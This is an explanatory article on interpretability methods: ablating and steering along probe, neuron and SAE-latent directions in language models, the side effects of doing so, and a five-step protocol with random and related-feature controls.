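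Let w₁ be the direction for "politician" and w₂ the direction for "political", with a cosine of 0.3. On a politician's name in political text, h = w₁ + w₂, and both readings are 1.3. Removing w₁ lowers the "politician" reading to 0 and the "political" reading to 0.91. Strong steering has a larger side effect, since adding 5w₁ on text with neither feature raises the "political" reading to 1.5, which is higher than the reading of 1 on political text that names no politician.

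Removing a probe's direction can be more misleading if the training data tilted that direction towards a correlated feature. In the earlier example with D = 0.8 and feature directions at right angles, the probe points along w₁ + 0.8w₂. Removing this direction from the activation for a politician's name in political text lowers the "politician" reading from 1 to −0.10 and the "political" reading from 1 to 0.12. If the network used only "political", its behaviour would still change, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it uses "politician".

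A researcher can protect a known related feature during steering only by assuming how later layers read it. If they read "political" along w₂, steering along the part of w₁ at right angles to w₂ leaves that reading unchanged. But later layers might instead read "political" along a direction at right angles to w₁, which cancels the interference. Steering along w₁ would then leave the reading unchanged, while steering along the adjusted direction would change it.

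Ablating a polysemantic neuron removes its contribution to every feature it responds to. Ablating one of several redundant neurons may have no effect, as with the six neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a vowel after "an". If a general latent has absorption gaps, ablating it doesn't affect the cases it misses.

### French neurons and language directions

Gurnee and colleagues tested what they called context neurons, which fire mainly on one kind of text, such as French, Go code or US patents. They ablated a neuron by setting it to zero on every token and measured the change in the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. Ablating a French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. If the loss on French were 3 in both models, these increases would lower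 the typical probability of the correct token by about 21% in the smaller model and 0.6% in the larger one.

Setting one of 12,288 neurons to zero increased the loss on French text by 8%, which is good evidence that the small model uses the neuron to predict French. The loss on other kinds of text barely changed, but this is weaker evidence of a specialised role than it seems, because the neuron barely activates on most other text and setting it to zero there changes almost nothing.

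The 0.2% result has several possible explanations. The larger model has 43 times as many neurons, and the effect is 40 times smaller, as one would expect if both models spread their processing of French over a similar share of their neurons. Two models are too few to establish that this holds generally. Other neurons might also compensate for the ablated one, or the larger model might rely more on the individual words. Ablating many French neurons together would help test whether they compensate for one another.

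Ablation also does not show whether the neuron represents the French language itself. The neuron fired on French names and other words strongly associated with France in non-French text. Similarly, many of the code neurons did not fire on comments within code. Gurnee and colleagues thought the neurons seemed monosemantic but stressed how hard this is to prove, partly because a researcher would first have to define what counts as French.

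The labels "French text" and "anything to do with France" both predict a higher loss on French text after the intervention. Measuring the loss on French names in English text would show whether the neuron also matters there. An average over all English text would hide any such effect. If these names were 1% of the tokens and the loss on them rose by 8%, the average would rise by only about 0.08%.

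*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tested directions for whole languages in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each layer, the method finds the main directions in which activations vary across translated sentence pairs and picks the one that best separates the two languages. The table shows the share of Chinese characters in Qwen 3.5 2B's output after steering at layer 18 with a strength of five times the average gap between the languages. The random direction produces a change of the same size.

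| Steering | Unchanged | Language direction | Random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to Chinese | Almost 0 | 0.994 | 0.027 |
| Chinese to English | 0.890 | 0.001 | 0.866 |

Removing the direction had much less effect. When the model was writing Chinese, removal in early and middle layers left the share close to 0.890, and removal at the last layer caused the largest drop, to 0.176. At most layers, the direction can be enough to switch the language without being necessary to maintain it. Srivastav suggests that it is one part of a broader representation of language.

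### Steering changes other concepts too

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured how often steering one concept affects others. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could control how strongly two labels, such as "science" and "positive", correlated. They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B.

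As detectors, the latents looked well separated. Most were informative about only one concept, although a probe generally needed about ten latents to reach its full accuracy. Mueller and colleagues then tested the latents by steering:

1. Choose the latent whose activation correlates most with a concept.
2. Set it to five times its highest value in the training data.
3. Decode the latents and add back the SAE's original reconstruction error, so that only the steered latent causes a change.
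4. Use probes on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept change.

Their selectivity score divides the absolute change in the target by the sum of the absolute changes in all values of the other concepts. A score of 1 means the side effects add up to as much as the intended effect. The table gives the scores when two of the labels have a correlation of 0.1. The last kind of SAE is trained on the differences between the activations of paired sentences.

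| SAE | Pythia 70M, average | Pythia 70M, best | Gemma 2 2B, average | Gemma 2 2B, best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

At a score of 0.29, the side effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended effect. Since this total covers roughly eight other values, the average side effect is about 40% as large as the intended one. Raising the correlation to 0.9 did not consistently lower the scores, so correlated training data cannot be the main cause.

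Steering two latents together changed a concept by almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. Overlapping directions would produce the same result, so this additivity does not show that the mechanisms are independent. In the formula α(u·v), the effects of two steering directions add up, and each direction still changes every reading it overlaps with.

The study used simple sentences and measured effects with probes on the last layer, not in generated text, so some of the measured side effects might never appear in the model's output. Even so, the results show that a latent that detects one feature selectively can still affect others when used for steering.

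### What feeds a probe and what drives the output

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates the outputs of a model's MLPs with sparse latents. For each prompt, they identified the latents that contribute most to a probe's score and those that contribute most to the model's predicted next token. They then ablated the latents found only in the first set, only in the second, or in both, on 50 prompts per concept.

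The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B. Each cell gives the average probe score after ablation and the share of prompts on which the predicted token changed.

| Concept | Score before ablation | Probe-only latents | Output-only latents | Shared latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3, 0% | 101.8, 100% | 36.5, 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1, 0% | 28.7, 100% | 0.6, 30% |
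| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4, 0% | −20.9, 92% | −11.2, 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8, 25% | 41.8, 100% | 2.9, 67% |

For the first three concepts, the probe-only latents affected the probe's score but never the predicted token. The result for truthfulness was less clear. The smaller Llama 3.2 1B showed much the same separation, except that its truthfulness probe was barely better than chance and ablation hardly changed the probe's score.

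This pattern partly follows from how Palit and colleagues selected the latents. They chose the output-only latents because these supported the predicted token, and there were roughly two to four times as many of them as probe-only latents. The experiment did not include a random set of latents of the same size, so it is unclear how many tokens would have changed anyway. About half of the latents behind each probe's score also contributed to the output, so Palit and colleagues' conclusion that the two circuits do not overlap is too strong.

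The next token is also a narrow measure of whether a model uses a concept. A model may predict a full stop at the end of a toxic sentence whether or not it represents the sentence as toxic, but that representation could later determine whether the model refuses a request.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, chose an output more closely tied to the probed concept and included random controls. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly and asked it whether factual statements were true. A probe at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked 16,384 SAE latents by how closely their decoder directions matched the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in each latent. Only two latents were in the top 16 of both rankings.

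The next table shows the effect of ablating different sets of 16 latents. "Shift in probe score" is relative to the original score.

| Latents ablated | Answers changed | Shift in probe score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest effect of small changes | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
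| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Intervening on the latents closest to the probe's direction changed few answers, partly because a latent that rarely fires contributes little, whatever its direction. Choosing latents by both direction and activation gave the most effective set. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers. The network therefore uses the direction, but most of its answers did not depend on it, even though the probe was almost perfect.

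Every answer was still "True" or "False", so damage to the model does not explain the changes. In one run, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of causal control. It is, but this test cannot show whether the latents represent the truth of the statement or a tendency to answer "True".

### A minimal protocol

Tiwari and colleagues cite work by Marc Canby and others on two requirements for an intervention. It should be complete, meaning that it removes all of the target feature, and selective, meaning that it leaves other features alone. These requirements can conflict when directions overlap, so a researcher needs to measure both. A minimal test has five steps:

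1. List the related features that could explain the probe's result, and choose texts or tasks on which they predict different effects.
2. Remove the direction or ablate the neurons, and train a new probe to check whether the feature is still readable. Then steer in both directions at several strengths.
3. Repeat the interventions with at least 19 random directions that change the activations by the same amount.
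4. Repeat them with directions for the related features.
5. At every strength, measure the damage to unrelated text and tasks, and compare the directions at equal levels of damage.

For the French neuron, step 1 could use four kinds of text. The table shows where ablation should raise the loss under each explanation.

| Text | French language | Anything French | Romance languages | General damage |
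| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French text about chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| English text about Paris | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spanish text about chess | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| English text about chess | No | No | No | Yes |

The test uses 19 random directions because a tested direction no different from them would then have the largest effect of all 20 only one time in 20. Matching the size of the change is essential when removing a direction, because a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space contains on average only 1/4,096 of the squared length of the activations. For a neuron, the equivalent control is a set of other neurons that contribute about as much to the residual stream on the same text.

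Having a larger effect than random directions is an easy test to pass, because random directions are nearly at right angles to almost every feature. The comparison can rule out general disturbance as the cause of the effect, but not an overlapping feature, so step 4 is necessary. If steering along "political" changes the output as much as steering along "politician", the researcher has no evidence that the network uses the narrower feature.

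Srivastav's results show why damage should be measured separately. On 200 school science questions, moderate steering towards Chinese lowered the accuracy of Qwen 3.5 2B from 92.0% to 80.5%. Most of the loss came from badly formatted replies, since 92.5% of the valid answers were correct. With strong steering, every reply contained Chinese but none had a valid answer, so the strongest setting would have looked best if only language had been measured.

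If the model's behaviour stays the same after the feature is removed but a new probe still finds the feature, the removal was incomplete and the test is inconclusive. If the new probe falls to chance and the behaviour stays the same, the behaviour probably does not depend on that feature at that layer, although a linear probe could miss information stored in another form. Ravichander and colleagues point out that it is harder to interpret a model failing after the removal. The model may have needed the feature, or it may have lost something else along with it.
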